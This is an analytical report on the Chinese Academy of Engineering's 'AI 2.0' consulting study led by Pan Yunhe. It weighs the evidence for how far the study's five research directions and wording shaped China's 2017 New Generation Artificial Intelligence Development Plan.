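# The Chinese Academy of Engineering's AI 2.0 studies and China's 2017 AI development plan

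## What were the AI 2.0 studies, and what did they propose?

In July 2017, China's central government released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the Plan), a national programme for AI with goals that run to 2030. In the two years or so before that, the Chinese Academy of Engineering ran a study of what its members called "AI 2.0", a new stage of AI that they thought China should prepare for. The study and the Plan overlap a good deal, but it is harder to say how much of the Plan came from the academy, partly because the academy gave the government some of its advice in private.

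### The academy and the government it advises

The Chinese Academy of Engineering is a body of elected engineers, and membership is China's highest academic title in engineering. According to the academy's *Profile*, it has nine divisions, and its General Assembly elects new members every two years. The academy is also part of the state. In its 2019 budget, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it describes itself as a ministerial-level institution directly under the State Council.

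The State Council is China's cabinet, and its plans are instructions to the rest of government. In a notice at the start of the Plan's Chinese text, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the State Council tells every province and ministry to carry out the Plan. The notice is dated 8 July, while DigiChina's English *Full Translation* (2017) gives the release date as 20 July.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering advises the government mainly through consulting projects, in which a group of members studies a problem and makes recommendations. Its current rules for these projects, *中国工程院科技战略咨询项目管理办法* (2025), were issued ten years after the AI 2.0 project, so the details may have differed then. Under the current rules, a "major" project lasts one to two years and needs at least ten members from at least three divisions. The central leadership can assign a topic, and ministries and academy members can suggest one.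 At the end, the team submits a full report and a short version of about 3,000 characters, and it must send at least one recommendation or report to the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. It may also publish, but "cautiously" and within limits. Teams are also supposed to push for their results to win written approval from leaders or a place in ministry policy, so they have good reason to say that the government took their advice.

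The Ministry of Science and Technology handles much of the state's research funding, including the large programmes known as megaprojects. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) traces megaprojects to a 2006 science plan, which set up sixteen of them to run until 2020. In July 2016 the government announced fifteen more, under the name "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", for fields such as quantum communication and neuroscience. "Artificial Intelligence 2.0", which Ding lists as a proposal by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, joined them in February 2017 as the sixteenth. Critics complain that megaprojects take money away from research that scientists propose themselves.

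In its 2020 call for applications to the AI megaproject (*科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*), the Ministry of Science and Technology offered 560 million yuan, about 80 million dollars at the time, for 22 research tasks. Applicants for the applied tasks had to bring at least two yuan from other sources for each yuan from the state.

### The project and its members

The study, "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China", was a major consulting project that ran from 2015 to 2017. Pan Yunhe proposed and led it, according to the publisher's description of Pan's later book, *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pan is a computer scientist, a former president of Zhejiang University and a former vice president of the academy. The Computer History Museum's biography *Yunhe Pan* credits Pan with work on computer-aided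 design and computer art, and with the concept of "cross-media intelligence", which became one of the five directions of AI 2.0.

The best public guide to who else took part is the acknowledgements section of Pan's December 2016 paper in the journal *Engineering*. Pan thanks eight professors for helpful conversations: Li Wei, Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning, Wu Cheng, Li Bohu, Chen Zuoning, Chen Chun and Zhuang Yueting. Within a few months, all of them except Chen Zuoning had published survey papers on parts of AI 2.0. This overlap suggests that these people divided the subject among themselves, though the acknowledgements are not a list of members.

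Pan's paper, the surveys and the book are public, but the reports that a project of this kind must submit to the government are not. Comparisons of the project with the Plan therefore have to rely on what the project's members wrote for other researchers, which may be vaguer about money and targets than what they told officials.

### Pan's case for a new stage of AI

Pan's 2016 paper begins with three failures. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reported that robot research was a spectacular disappointment and ought to stop. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to build a "fifth-generation" computer that could reason, with 1,000 processing units working in parallel. After ten years and $850 million, the project had made no breakthrough on the main technical problems. The third failure was Cyc, an attempt begun in 1984 to write down all of human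 common sense by hand as a machine-readable encyclopedia. (Pan says it started at Stanford, but it began at a research consortium in Texas.) By the end of the 1990s, search engines and the web had overtaken Cyc.

Pan blames all three on a mismatch between AI and its "information environment", meaning the data, networks and devices around it. This explanation fits Cyc well, since people were typing in knowledge by hand just as the web began to supply it in bulk. It fits the other two less well. Pan concludes from the Japanese project that software and new ideas should lead and hardware should follow, and says little about Lighthill except that AI was in its infancy. So Pan asserts a common cause without fully showing it. Pan's argument still depends on it, because the next claim is that research and the information environment both drive AI, and that the environment, along with the social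 goals that come with it, is always the stronger force. If that is right, a big enough change outside the laboratory brings on a new stage of AI.

Pan finds four such changes:

- Phones, wearable devices, sensors and connected vehicles have spread everywhere. The world used to consist of physical things and human society, and it now has a third part, cyberspace, that interacts with both.
- Demand has moved outside the universities. Cities, hospitals, factories, logistics firms and carmakers want AI, where earlier research followed academic curiosity.
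- The goal has shifted. Researchers once wanted a computer to simulate a human mind. Pan sees them turning to systems that join people with machines, systems that organise crowds over the internet, and very large systems such as a whole city.
- AI now runs on big data, much of it from sensors and in mixed forms such as video with sound. Pan expects this to cause trouble for the Turing test, which judges a machine by an exchange of symbols.

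Pan draws a preliminary definition from this: AI 2.0 is a new generation of AI "based on the new information environment and new development goals". This definition specifies a period and a set of purposes but no technique. A few months later, in *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2017) defined AI 2.0 by its qualities instead. It is "more explainable, robust, open, and general", and it combines machine learning from data with guidance from human knowledge. A technique can fit the first definition without fitting the second. Deep learning, the method behind most of the successes of 2016, was plainly a product of the new environment, yet Pan complained that its models were hard to explain and did not generalise well. The term AI 2.0 therefore covered both developments that had already happened and improvements that were still hoped for.

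Pan's emphasis on environment and demand was also an argument for China in particular. Pan could cite "intelligent city" schemes in more than 330 Chinese cities, worth over 80 billion yuan; a search-engine market of about 60 billion yuan in 2014; and industrial robot sales that rose 54 percent that year, to 56,000. If data and demand drive AI, a country with that much of both would be well placed. Had Pan ranked basic research first, the paper would have had to focus on the places where that research was strongest, and its own examples (Google, DeepMind and IBM) show that those were outside China.

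### The five directions

Pan recommended five lines of research for China, and all five reappear in the Plan's opening section.

Big data intelligence means turning large amounts of data into knowledge, and that knowledge into intelligent behaviour. Pan's main example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 after training on games, including games against itself. Pan's other example is a Google data centre where DeepMind's software adjusted 120 variables, such as fans and cooling, and improved power efficiency by 15 percent. Pan says this saved hundreds of billions of dollars, which cannot be right because Google's parent company took in only about 90 billion dollars in all of 2016. Efficiency gains would still matter in China, where Pan said data centres used about as much electricity as the Three Gorges dam produced. Pan suggested using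 big data intelligence in medicine, the economy and city management.

Crowd intelligence (群体智能, also translated as "swarm" or "collective" intelligence) is problem-solving by many people and machines linked over the internet. It ranges in difficulty from handing out small tasks, through complex workflows, to whole communities working on a problem together. In EyeWire, a game from Princeton University, 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries coloured in images of nerve tissue from the retina to help researchers trace how the cells connect. Wikipedia is a more familiar example. Pan thought the theory was still preliminary and wanted work on how to keep such crowds orderly, safe and able to learn, for use in science and the economy.

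Cross-media intelligence is the attempt to have machines combine text, images, sound and video, much as a person combines sight, sound and language when watching a street scene. Pan's examples are programs that write a text description of a video and the game *Pokémon Go*, which lays computer graphics over the live picture from a phone's camera. The proposed uses are security, design and the digital creative industries. Pan credits the idea of cross-media computing to "Chinese scientists", and the 2008 paper cited for it is by Pan and three co-authors.

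With hybrid-augmented intelligence, people and machines work together and do better than either would alone, which Pan writes as "1 + 1 > 2". Its uses include surgery performed jointly by a surgeon and a machine, exoskeletons, wearable devices, robotics and teaching aids. The case for this direction rests partly on Pan's 2016 forecast that machines could overtake people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within 60 years. Ten years on, 60 years looks far too long, since AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics and carry out long software projects largely on their own.

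Autonomous intelligent systems are machines that run themselves, such as driverless vehicles and unmanned aircraft. The listed uses also include service robots and automated factories. Pan argued against robots that copy animals or people, writing that most of them had failed in use. Pan's example was a four-legged "mechanical mule" that the US military tried before going back to unmanned combat vehicles. Pan thought that making existing machinery intelligent was easier and cheaper, and that it was especially important for Chinese manufacturers.

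Besides the five directions, Pan called for scientists and think tanks to cooperate across borders. The paper has no timetable, budget or targets for industry.

### The surveys of early 2017 and the later book

*Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, a journal whose editor-in-chief was Pan, devoted its January 2017 issue to AI 2.0. The publisher's page dates Pan's editorial 27 February, still almost five months before the Plan. The issue also contains six surveys and five research papers, including one on a perception system for robotic cars that its developers had tested in city traffic for eight years.

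Four of the surveys each cover all or much of one direction: big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media analysis and unmanned systems. The other two cover machine perception and manufacturing. The next issue covered hybrid-augmented intelligence. The surveys' topics closely match the starting points that a new expert group chose when it met on 1 September 2016, after the ministry had commissioned the academy to draft a strategy to 2030. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) lists these as big data, group intelligence, perception and cross-media reasoning, hybrid intelligence, unmanned systems and new applications. At least one team of authors had policy in mind, since the perception survey's abstract ends with the hope that "future plans for AI 2.0" will give its topics prominence.

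They also add technical content to topics that Pan's paper had covered in a paragraph or two each. On big data, *Challenges and opportunities* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2017, with Pan as a co-author) describes a move from models that learn from data alone to models that also follow logical rules. It also describes a move from narrow tasks to "artificial general intelligence", which seems slightly at odds with Pan's 60 years. But it uses the term to mean the ability to learn from experience, which is much less demanding than matching people at everything.

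In *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017) take a firmer position on hybrid intelligence than Pan does. They argue that machines can never completely replace humans, however intelligent they become, because human life is too uncertain and its problems too open-ended. They distinguish two designs. One keeps a person in the loop, working with the machine. The other builds a model of human thinking, such as intuition or a sense of cause and effect, into the learning system, so a system they call "hybrid" does not always involve a human.

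All this work comes from a small circle, and the journal's own editor led the project, so the surveys are poor evidence that other researchers had accepted the five directions as the right way to divide up AI. They do show that the academy's people had published the scheme, in some detail, before the State Council issued the Plan. A second special issue, which Pan (2018) introduced, came out too late to be evidence of that order.

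Springer released the English e-book on 9 June 2026, nearly nine years after the Plan, and presents it as the outcome of the consulting project. The book has a chapter for each of the five directions, but its title uses the Plan's term, "new-generation" AI, instead of the project's "AI 2.0". In its publisher's note, Springer also credits Pan with a "pivotal role" in drafting the Plan. Springer made this claim on behalf of an interested party long after the event, so it needs support from documents from 2016 and 2017.

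## Who drafted the Plan, and what part did the academy play?

Neither the State Council nor the officials who explained the Plan in July 2017 named the people who wrote it. In the opening lines of the Chinese text, the State Council says only that the Plan follows the instructions of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council itself, which shows who had authority over the Plan but not who wrote it. The best evidence of who wrote it is a short notice on a university website.

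### The commission of September 2016

On 1 September 2016 the Chinese Academy of Engineering held a meeting to found an expert committee and discuss the "Artificial Intelligent Project 2.0 of China", as Fudan University called it in a notice dated the same day. Fudan announced that one of its deans, Professor Feng, had won a place in the committee's big data group. The university also said the meeting was held because the Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned the academy to draw up a "medium and long term strategy" for AI to 2030, and that the meeting followed an idea "approved by the governor of China".

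China has no governor, so the phrase is probably a rough translation of "national leader", a Chinese term that covers vice-premiers and others as well as the president and the premier. It therefore does not identify anyone. Fudan also did not say whose idea AI 2.0 was. Ding lists it as a proposal by the academy, and under the academy's current rules its project teams are supposed to seek this kind of approval. Most likely, then, academy members made a proposal, a leader endorsed it, and the ministry asked the academy to work it out in detail. Fudan's notice directly supports the last two steps, but the link to the academy's own proposal is an inference.

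The notice is good evidence for the commission. Fudan wrote it more than ten months before the Plan came out, when there was no finished Plan to take credit for. The university wanted to advertise Feng's appointment and had no obvious reason to invent a request from a ministry. The notice's headline puts Feng in the "compilation group", and "compilation" is probably 编制, the usual Chinese word for drawing up an official plan.

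It is less clear what the group was compiling. "Project 2.0" sounds like a research programme, which is what the academy's proposal became when it joined the megaprojects, but a "medium and long term strategy" sounds more like the Plan. The academy may have worked on both, since the ministry later treated the megaproject as a way of carrying out the Plan. The year 2030 does not settle the question, because the government had already used it for the fifteen megaprojects it announced that July.

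Three months after the meeting, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) urged China to "plan and implement strategies as soon as possible". The academy already had its commission by then, so the paper makes more sense as the public case for a strategy in preparation than as the proposal that started the process.

### From the megaproject to the Plan

The addition of "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to the megaprojects, which Ding dates to February 2017, is the clearest case of the government accepting something from the academy under the academy's own name for it. But this was a research programme, and its acceptance doesn't show what part the academy played in the Plan's coverage of industry, law, education and defence.

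The new megaproject's status also seems to have been unsettled for some months. *Major science innovation projects set for this year* (Zhang, 2017) reports that on 11 March the minister of science and technology, Wan Gang, told a news conference that China would launch all fifteen of its new projects that year. Fifteen is the old number, and although Zhang's report mentions quantum computing, brain studies and advanced robotics, AI is not among Wan's examples. Wan may have used the published figure, but it seems more likely that the project was agreed only in principle in February, because in July a vice-minister still said it would join the set.

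That same spring Premier Li Keqiang put the words "artificial intelligence" into the government's annual work report for the first time. On 29 June, Wan told the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin that a national AI strategy running to 2030 was ready and would soon go out "for public review" (Ma and Zhang, 2017, *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*). The State Council's notice is dated 8 July, nine days later, which left hardly any time for consultation on a draft, if that is what Wan meant. His remarks do show that a text existed by the end of June and that the science minister announced it.

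Pan spoke at the same congress on the same day. Liu (2017), in *How does AI reshape the world?*, gives the subject as "the new generation of AI in China". The minister and the leader of the academy's project were therefore both promoting AI at the congress three weeks before the Plan's release. Pan was using the term that would appear in the Plan's title, and had already used it in the 2016 definition of AI 2.0.

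The day after the release, Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister who also headed the ministry's Party group, gave a long interview to the state news agency Xinhua. Wang explained the goals, the risks and the ministry's next steps, but did not mention the academy. Wang came closest to acknowledging it early in the interview, when he said that the scientific and technological community calls the new stage of AI "new-generation AI", crediting the name to researchers in general.

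Another vice-minister, Li Meng, said that the Plan rested on "our judgement and vision" of Chinese science and technology, as quoted in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). Neither official described the drafting or mentioned anyone who might have helped, so their failure to mention the academy is only weak evidence that it wasn't involved. They were also presenting government policy, and a ministry doing that has little reason to share the credit.

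### What participants said later

The closest thing to a first-hand claim dates from June 2020, when Wu Fei, Pan and others published a paper on the Plan, *Towards a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Many of the paper's authors had "participated in different stages" of the Plan, according to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China’s New Generation of AI*.

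"Stages" is a loose word that could also cover advising the ministry after the Plan came out or running one of the research projects under it. Synced's dates for the Plan, 2015 to 2030, are more revealing, because the State Council issued the Plan in 2017 and the academy began its study in 2015. If the dates came from the authors, they regarded the academy's study as the first stage of the Plan. People who had worked on the study could easily see it that way, but nothing in the ministry's explanations from 2017 supports the earlier start.

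The authors also had an interest in how the story was told. Shi (2020), in *China Daily*, describes them as a team of 12 company founders and researchers. *A Panorama of AI in China*, an alumni article from the University of Science and Technology of China, lists Pan as the corresponding author. One of the first authors, Zhu Mingjie, ran CraiditX, which sells financial institutions AI for risk management, and others came from firms such as ByteDance and Meituan. A Shanghai association for young AI scientists organised the paper, with Pan as one of its two chairs and a city government commission overseeing it. Zhu spoke of publishing "on behalf of the major players" in Chinese AI.

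The claim may still be true, since participants are the people who would know, but their testimony is strongest where an older source supports it. Fudan's notice supports the general claim that academy experts took part in preparing a national strategy. It also makes it plausible that Pan had the "pivotal role" in drafting that Springer, the publisher of his later book, describes. The only evidence of how large that role was, and of who else wrote or rewrote the text, is the participants' word.

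### The advisory committee of November 2017

People who credit the academy with the Plan can also cite the advisory committee announced as work on it began. At a ministry meeting to start that work on 15 November 2017, Wang Zhigang, by then in line to become minister, announced a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee, headed by Pan. CSET lists all 27 members: Pan, 16 other academicians from the Chinese Academy of Engineering or the Chinese Academy of Sciences (its counterpart for the natural sciences), five other scholars and five people from industry.

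Six of the eight professors whom Pan had thanked in the 2016 paper were on the committee: Li Wei, Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning, Wu Cheng, Li Bohu and Chen Chun. Chen Zuoning and Zhuang Yueting were not. CSET's list puts these six ahead of the other academicians, five of them in the order Pan had used. That hints that the ministry built the committee around Pan's circle, although both lists may just follow some convention of rank or subject.

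The overlap shows that the ministry trusted these people after the Plan came out, but not that they wrote it. The committee was formed four months after the release, and its task was to advise on "major deployments" in AI. Min Wanli, one of the industry members, told a Chinese business newspaper that the job was to give the government professional and strategic guidance.

Pan's earlier posts would also have made Pan an obvious choice. In July 2018, China's education ministry also named Pan chief of its own AI expert advisory group (*Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education*, 2018). The six professors were prominent too, and few senior academicians work on AI. A ministry looking for eminent advisers might have picked much the same group even if the academy had played no part in the Plan.

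The committee's membership is an incomplete guide even to who worked on AI 2.0. Zhuang, the lead author of the big data survey, was not a member, and 20 of the 27 members were neither Pan nor anyone he had thanked. A list of the Plan's drafting group would be far better evidence, but the closest thing to one is Fudan's notice, which names only Feng.

### AlphaGo and the American reports

Two professors who advised on the Plan called AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 a "Sputnik moment" that made Chinese officials rethink their approach to AI, according to a 2017 press report cited by Ding. The Chinese military also drew lessons from the match and held a workshop on what it meant for command and decision-making.

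The academy's project began in 2015, before the AlphaGo match, so the match cannot have prompted it. But the match may well have changed how officials received the project, because within six months of the match the academy had a leader's approval and the ministry's commission. Pan's paper also emphasized AlphaGo, so the academy's members plainly saw that the match helped their case. The professors' remark is also modest independent evidence that the government consulted academics on the Plan, though Ding does not say whether the two professors belonged to the academy's project.

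In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and searches for the subject on Baidu, China's main search engine, jumped. Ding reports that some analysts see enough similarity between those reports and the Plan to conclude that the Chinese drafters knew them well. That may be right, and the American reports could have shaped the draft in the eight months or so before Wan declared it ready. But they could not have caused the decision to prepare one, because the academy already had its commission by 1 September 2016.

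Ding warns against "mirror-imaging", the assumption that another government reacts to events as one's own would. The Plan itself contains some evidence of foreign influence, since the State Council says there that the main developed countries are hurrying out AI plans and that China has to respond at the national level. But that passage could refer to several countries, and it could have come from the ministry as easily as from the academy.

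### Was it the ministry's plan?

Some foreign analysts who read the Plan when it came out thought the Ministry of Science and Technology was behind it. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argued this most firmly in their part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), writing that the Plan was "clearly driven" by a "waning" ministry and the science bureaucracy around it. They pointed out that the Plan ties AI to nearly every other state science programme, gives a leading role to a high-level group on science reform, and places a new office to promote it inside the ministry.

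This is an inference from who gained power under the Plan to who was behind it. It is reasonable up to a point, since a ministry that gained so much from a plan probably had a strong influence on it. Fudan's notice also supports it, because the ministry ordered the strategy. But the ministry ordered it from the academy, and Triolo and Webster's evidence is about control of the programme, so it has little bearing on where the scientific priorities came from.

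In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, written the month after the release, Laskai argues that the ministry used the Plan to "reestablish its prerogative" over other ministries and over experts at the two academies, who had begun to steer China's AI research through projects such as "China AI 2.0". A simple contest between the ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering is hard to believe, because the academy had accepted a commission from the ministry in 2016, and in November 2017 the ministry gave academicians 17 of the 27 seats on its advisory committee.

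Laskai is more persuasive about what happened after the drafting, when the ministries were in charge and the academicians had a respected place. The promotion office brought together representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. The advisory committee could only advise, and CSET found Chinese media reports of just one further event that the whole committee attended, a promotion office conference in February 2019.

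Ding looks for rivalry mainly between government agencies. Under an "Internet Plus" and AI plan for 2016 to 2018, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator all had a mandate to advance the AI industry. The Plan put the new promotion office under the science ministry and, Ding notes, did not mention the other three. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own AI action plan. But Ding relies on a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, evidently Laskai, for the idea that the science ministry was staking a claim, so Ding's and Laskai's accounts are not independent support for it.

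Ding's other argument, that much of the Plan's approach was already in older policies, is a stronger reason to think the academy's influence was limited. The 2006 science plan had called for home-grown innovation, and a national plan for emerging industries released in 2016 had listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks. The government was already convinced that the state should support AI, but the academy could add an account of which kind to support.

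The drafting of the 2006 plan is also a useful precedent. Premier Wen Jiabao had brought the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the science ministry together to write it, and some 2,000 officials, researchers and managers took part. Although scientists helped to write the plan, officials shifted it toward megaprojects as the work went on, a direction that many of the scientists disliked. In 2004 a group of prominent Chinese scientists attacked the draft in a special issue of *Nature*. No source shows a similar quarrel over AI, but the example is a reason not to assume that a text went through the ministry unchanged. Rogier Creemers, writing alongside Triolo and Webster, gives another reason when he says that some passages of the Plan seem to be there to "soothe ruffled feathers" in a bureaucracy that needs consensus.

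The ministry could therefore own the Plan while much of its scientific content came from the academy. Commissioning the work is an ordinary way to arrange this, and the ministry's later spending suggests that it happened. The ministry's 2018 call for applications to the AI megaproject, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, offered 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. It presented the megaproject as a way to carry out the Plan and organised it around "five directions", which are the same as the academy's five. By then, the ministry was using the academy's division of the subject to allocate state research money. This is better evidence of the academy's influence than the seats on the advisory committee, though it concerns only research. Neither the call nor Fudan's notice indicates who wrote the Plan's provisions on industry, law or defence.

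## Which AI 2.0 ideas appear in the Plan's text?

The Plan includes all five of the academy's directions, most of them several times, and a few of its phrases match papers by academy members almost word for word. It does not use the name "AI 2.0". The overlap is greatest in the passages on research and much smaller in those on courts, defence, schools and law.

### The name and the "new stage"

The label 人工智能2.0 does not occur in the Plan's Chinese text. The State Council writes 新一代人工智能, "new-generation AI", throughout, even for the megaproject that had joined the list as "Artificial Intelligence 2.0". Pan had already treated the two terms as synonyms in the 2016 definition and in the January 2017 editorial, where Pan wrote of "next-generation AI, namely AI 2.0". The difference between "new" and "next" comes only from translation. DigiChina also used "Next Generation" in the Plan's title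 at first, and changed it in 2018.

Pan kept using the term "AI 2.0" after the Plan came out. *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2018) begins with a summary of the Plan, including its goals for basic theory, so Pan evidently saw AI 2.0 and the Plan as the same enterprise.

The shared name is still weak evidence, because "new-generation" is a common phrase in Chinese policy, and an official who had never read Pan could have come up with "new-generation AI". The Plan also uses the phrase for smartphones and the Internet of Things.

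The Plan matches the explanation behind the name "AI 2.0" more closely than the name itself. In the Plan's opening section, the State Council says that AI has entered a "new stage" after more than 60 years, driven by the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks, brain science and strong demand from the economy and society. Pan's paper also covered 60 years of history and attributed the new stage to the internet, mobile devices, sensors, big data and social demand. The Plan adds supercomputing and brain science. Pan's paper ranks environment and demand above research, but in the Plan technology and demand drive AI "jointly" (共同驱动), and the first of the four basic principles is that science and technology should lead.

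### Where the five directions recur

The Plan sets out its research programme in three boxes, covering basic theories, key technologies and supporting platforms. The table gives the Chinese terms because the connections are harder to see in English. DigiChina translates 群体智能 (crowd intelligence) and its short form 群智 variously as "swarm", "mass", "collective", "group" and "crowd" intelligence, so someone reading only the English could easily mistake one topic for several.

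| Direction | Opening account of the "new stage" | 2020 goal | Box 1: basic theories | Box 2: key technologies | Box 3: platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big data intelligence | 大数据驱动知识学习 (learning knowledge from big data) | 大数据智能 | No. 1, 大数据智能理论 | No. 1, 知识计算引擎与知识服务技术 (knowledge computing engines and services) | None of its own; included in no. 1, the open-source platform |
| Cross-media intelligence | 跨媒体协同处理 (joint processing across media) | 跨媒体智能 | No. 2, 跨媒体感知计算理论 (perception and computing) | No. 2, 跨媒体分析推理技术 (analysis and reasoning) | None |
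| Crowd intelligence | 群体集成智能 (integrated crowd intelligence) | 群体智能 | No. 4, 群体智能理论 | No. 3, 群体智能关键技术 | No. 2, 群体智能服务平台 |
| Hybrid-augmented intelligence | 人机协同增强智能 (intelligence augmented by human–machine cooperation) | 混合增强智能 | No. 3, 混合增强智能理论 | No. 4, 混合增强智能新架构和新技术 | No. 3, 混合增强智能支撑平台 |
| Autonomous intelligent systems | 自主智能系统 | 自主智能系统 | No. 5, 自主协同控制与优化决策理论 (control and decision-making) | No. 5, 自主无人系统的智能技术 (unmanned systems) | No. 4, 自主无人系统支撑平台 |

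One entry in the table, which matches the first technology in Box 2 to big data intelligence, is a judgement. The technology's name does not include "big data", but the technology is about extracting knowledge from data automatically, which is what Pan meant by big data intelligence.

Parts of the Plan omit some of the AI 2.0 directions. Only three of the directions have their own platform in Box 3. In its goal for 2030, the State Council lists brain-inspired intelligence first, includes crowd, hybrid and autonomous intelligence, and leaves out big data and cross-media intelligence.

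The academy's five directions are an unusual way to divide up AI. A textbook would have chapters on machine learning, vision, language and robotics, none of which is among the five. Any government's AI plan in 2017 could have included "big data" and "autonomous systems", but "cross-media" and "hybrid-augmented" intelligence were much more particular to Pan's circle. A drafter working independently would have been unlikely to pick both of those along with the same three others.

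### The closest matches in wording

The closest thing to a copied phrase is about hybrid intelligence. The Chinese abstract of Zheng and colleagues' February 2017 survey lists the basic elements of one kind of hybrid system as 直觉推理与因果模型、记忆和知识演化 (intuitive reasoning and causal models, memory and knowledge evolution). The Plan's passage on hybrid theory has the same phrase, except that one character is replaced with a different word for "and". Box 1 repeats the phrase in slightly expanded form, next to "human in the loop" (人在回路), the survey's name for its other kind of hybrid system.

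The entry on unmanned systems in Box 2 also resembles a passage in the 2017 editorial, where Pan summarised a survey of the subject as covering unmanned vehicles, unmanned aircraft, service robots, space robots, marine robots and "unmanned workshops/intelligent plants". Box 2 lists the same six categories, and the last, 无人车间/智能工厂 ("unmanned workshops/intelligent factories"), has the same slash. The drafters added ships, railways and polar robots.

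The Plan's entries on cross-media intelligence seem to draw on two surveys. The theory entry in Box 1 covers sight, hearing and speech, then learning and an "engine" for perception, in the same order as the description of the perception survey in Pan's editorial. That survey's title includes the phrase "human-like and transhuman perception", and both ideas appear in the Plan, as 类人感知 and 超人感知. The name of the technology entry in Box 2, "cross-media analysis and reasoning", appears in the title of the other survey.

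### Crowd intelligence from the papers to the platforms

Pan's 2016 paper set out the research aims for crowd intelligence in a paragraph. *Crowd intelligence in AI 2.0 era* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2017) expanded that paragraph into a 29-page survey. The survey's Chinese title uses 群体智能, so this is the term behind the English "crowd intelligence". According to Pan's editorial, the survey relates the idea to crowdsourcing and human computation and describes four categories of platform.

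The theory entry in Box 1 covers how crowds are structured and organised, what incentives they need, how intelligence emerges from them, how they learn, and general models for computing with them. In the main text, the State Council adds that the theory should be "based on the internet" (基于互联网) and include incentive algorithms that are "expressible and computable". This is much closer to Pan's examples, Wikipedia and EyeWire, than to the flock of drones that DigiChina's word "swarm" may suggest.

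Box 2 lists engineering tasks based on the theory, including gathering knowledge from a crowd, collaboration and sharing, evaluation and evolution, and "self-maintenance and safe interaction". These cover most of what Pan had wanted. The requirement that the technology support crowds of tens of millions across the country is new. One item, on coordinated decisions and control for "mobile" crowds, could refer to people with phones or to groups of robots.

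Box 3 lists six systems to build. One is for science and technology and another is for the sharing economy, which fits the two uses Pan proposed. Two more are for software that crowds develop, test and improve. The emphasis on software may reflect the interests of Li Wei and two co-authors, who worked at a state laboratory for software development at Beihang University, though software is also an obvious use for computer scientists to think of.

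Each level of the Plan therefore has a counterpart to Pan's paragraph on crowd intelligence, and each counterpart is more specific than Pan's version. Some of that detail could come from the published survey, but the national scale and the list of systems look more like the work of people designing a state programme.

### "General" or "common" AI

The last item under big data theory in Box 1 is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, mathematical models and theories of data-driven 通用 AI. DigiChina translates 通用人工智能 as "common AI". In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) translates it as "general artificial intelligence" and treats it as a sign that the Plan made generalizable intelligence a core research target. If Johnson is right, China's government has been aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2017.

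"General" is probably a better translation of 通用 than DigiChina's "common". 通用人工智能 is the standard Chinese term for AGI, and the academy circle's big data survey had used the English term a few months earlier. DigiChina seems to use "common" out of habit, since it also translates 通用 that way in a phrase about computing paradigms, where "general" would fit better too.

This phrase occurs once, at the end of a list, and is not enough to support Johnson's larger claim. Johnson's other quotation from the Plan, a call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", is about models that work beyond their training data, a more modest aim. Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not mention AGI by name, which is hard to reconcile with quoting those same characters from the Plan. The word "general" also did not commit anyone to much. The big data survey had used it loosely, and in a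 draft of the 2018 megaproject call, China's Ministry of Science and Technology asked for "task-oriented" general intelligence for decisions under incomplete information.

The passage on hybrid intelligence is a better sign of ambition. In it, the State Council wants systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed" human levels. This goal does not contradict Pan's doubts about general machine intelligence, since a hybrid system can include a person.

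### What the Plan adds to the research programme

Box 1 has three theories beyond the academy's five: advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing for AI. The State Council puts the academy's five in a category for theory with clear applications, and the other three in a category for long-term research that might change how AI works altogether. Box 2 also has three extra technologies: virtual reality, chips and natural language processing.

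The Plan's description of the megaproject suggests where some of the six additions came from. In what the State Council calls the "1+N" arrangement, the "1" is the new AI megaproject. Its description includes the academy's five theories and the first five technologies of Box 2, but none of the additions. The "N" are other state programmes that should support AI, including existing ones for chips, brain science and quantum information. Brain-inspired computing, quantum computing and chips may therefore be in the boxes because the ministry already had programmes to connect them to. This is an inference, and it does not explain why virtual reality, language or machine learning were added.

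Machine learning is the Plan's most striking addition, because the academy's scheme did not make it a separate direction and it has since produced most of the progress in AI. The Plan's entry on machine learning includes Pan's earlier goals of making AI easier to explain and better at generalising.

### Applications, government and defence

Pan's paper gave six examples of what society wanted from AI: intelligent cities, digital economies, manufacturing, medicine, homes and vehicles. Pan also mentioned agriculture, logistics, education, finance and the environment. The Plan covers all eleven, but this overlap means little because almost anyone listing uses for AI in 2017 would have named most of them.

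The Plan has passages on courts, counter-terrorism and care for the elderly, which Pan's paper does not cover. Pan briefly suggests "intelligent security" as a use in the paper's cross-media section. In the Plan, the State Council calls for police products that combine video analysis with biometric identification, and says AI can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and play an "irreplaceable" part in keeping society stable.

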